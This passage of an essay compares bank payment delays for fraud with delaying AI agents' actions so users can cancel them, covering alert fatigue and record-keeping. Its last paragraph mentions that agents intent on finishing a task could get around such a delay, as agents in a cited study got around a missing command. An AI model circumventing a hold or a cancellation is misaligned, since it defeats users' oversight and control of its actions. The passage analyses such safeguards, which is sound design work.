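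It should also be easier to convince an agent's user to cancel an action than to convince a scam victim to cancel a payment. A scam victim often believes the payment is legitimate and argues with anyone who questions it. An agent's user usually wants to know about a mistake and has no reason to defend it. Even if a malicious web page has misled the agent, the user may not have seen that page.

Getting someone to review a delayed action may be harder for AI agents than for banks. Banks have fraud teams that contact customers about suspicious payments, and a customer who has sent half their savings will probably read a message about it. Someone whose agent causes six alerts a day may start to ignore them. The banks' results would be more relevant to a company that employs people to investigate held actions than to one that only shows its users a countdown.

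Agents' ordinary mistakes also differ from fraud because nobody is trying to avoid the safeguard. An agent that misunderstands a request won't choose a smaller transaction to stay below a limit. But an agent that keeps trying to finish a task could get around a delay, much as Ji and colleagues' agents got around a missing command. A company would need to record what its agent does after someone cancels an action. The British firm lacked this kind of information for 30% of its alerts.
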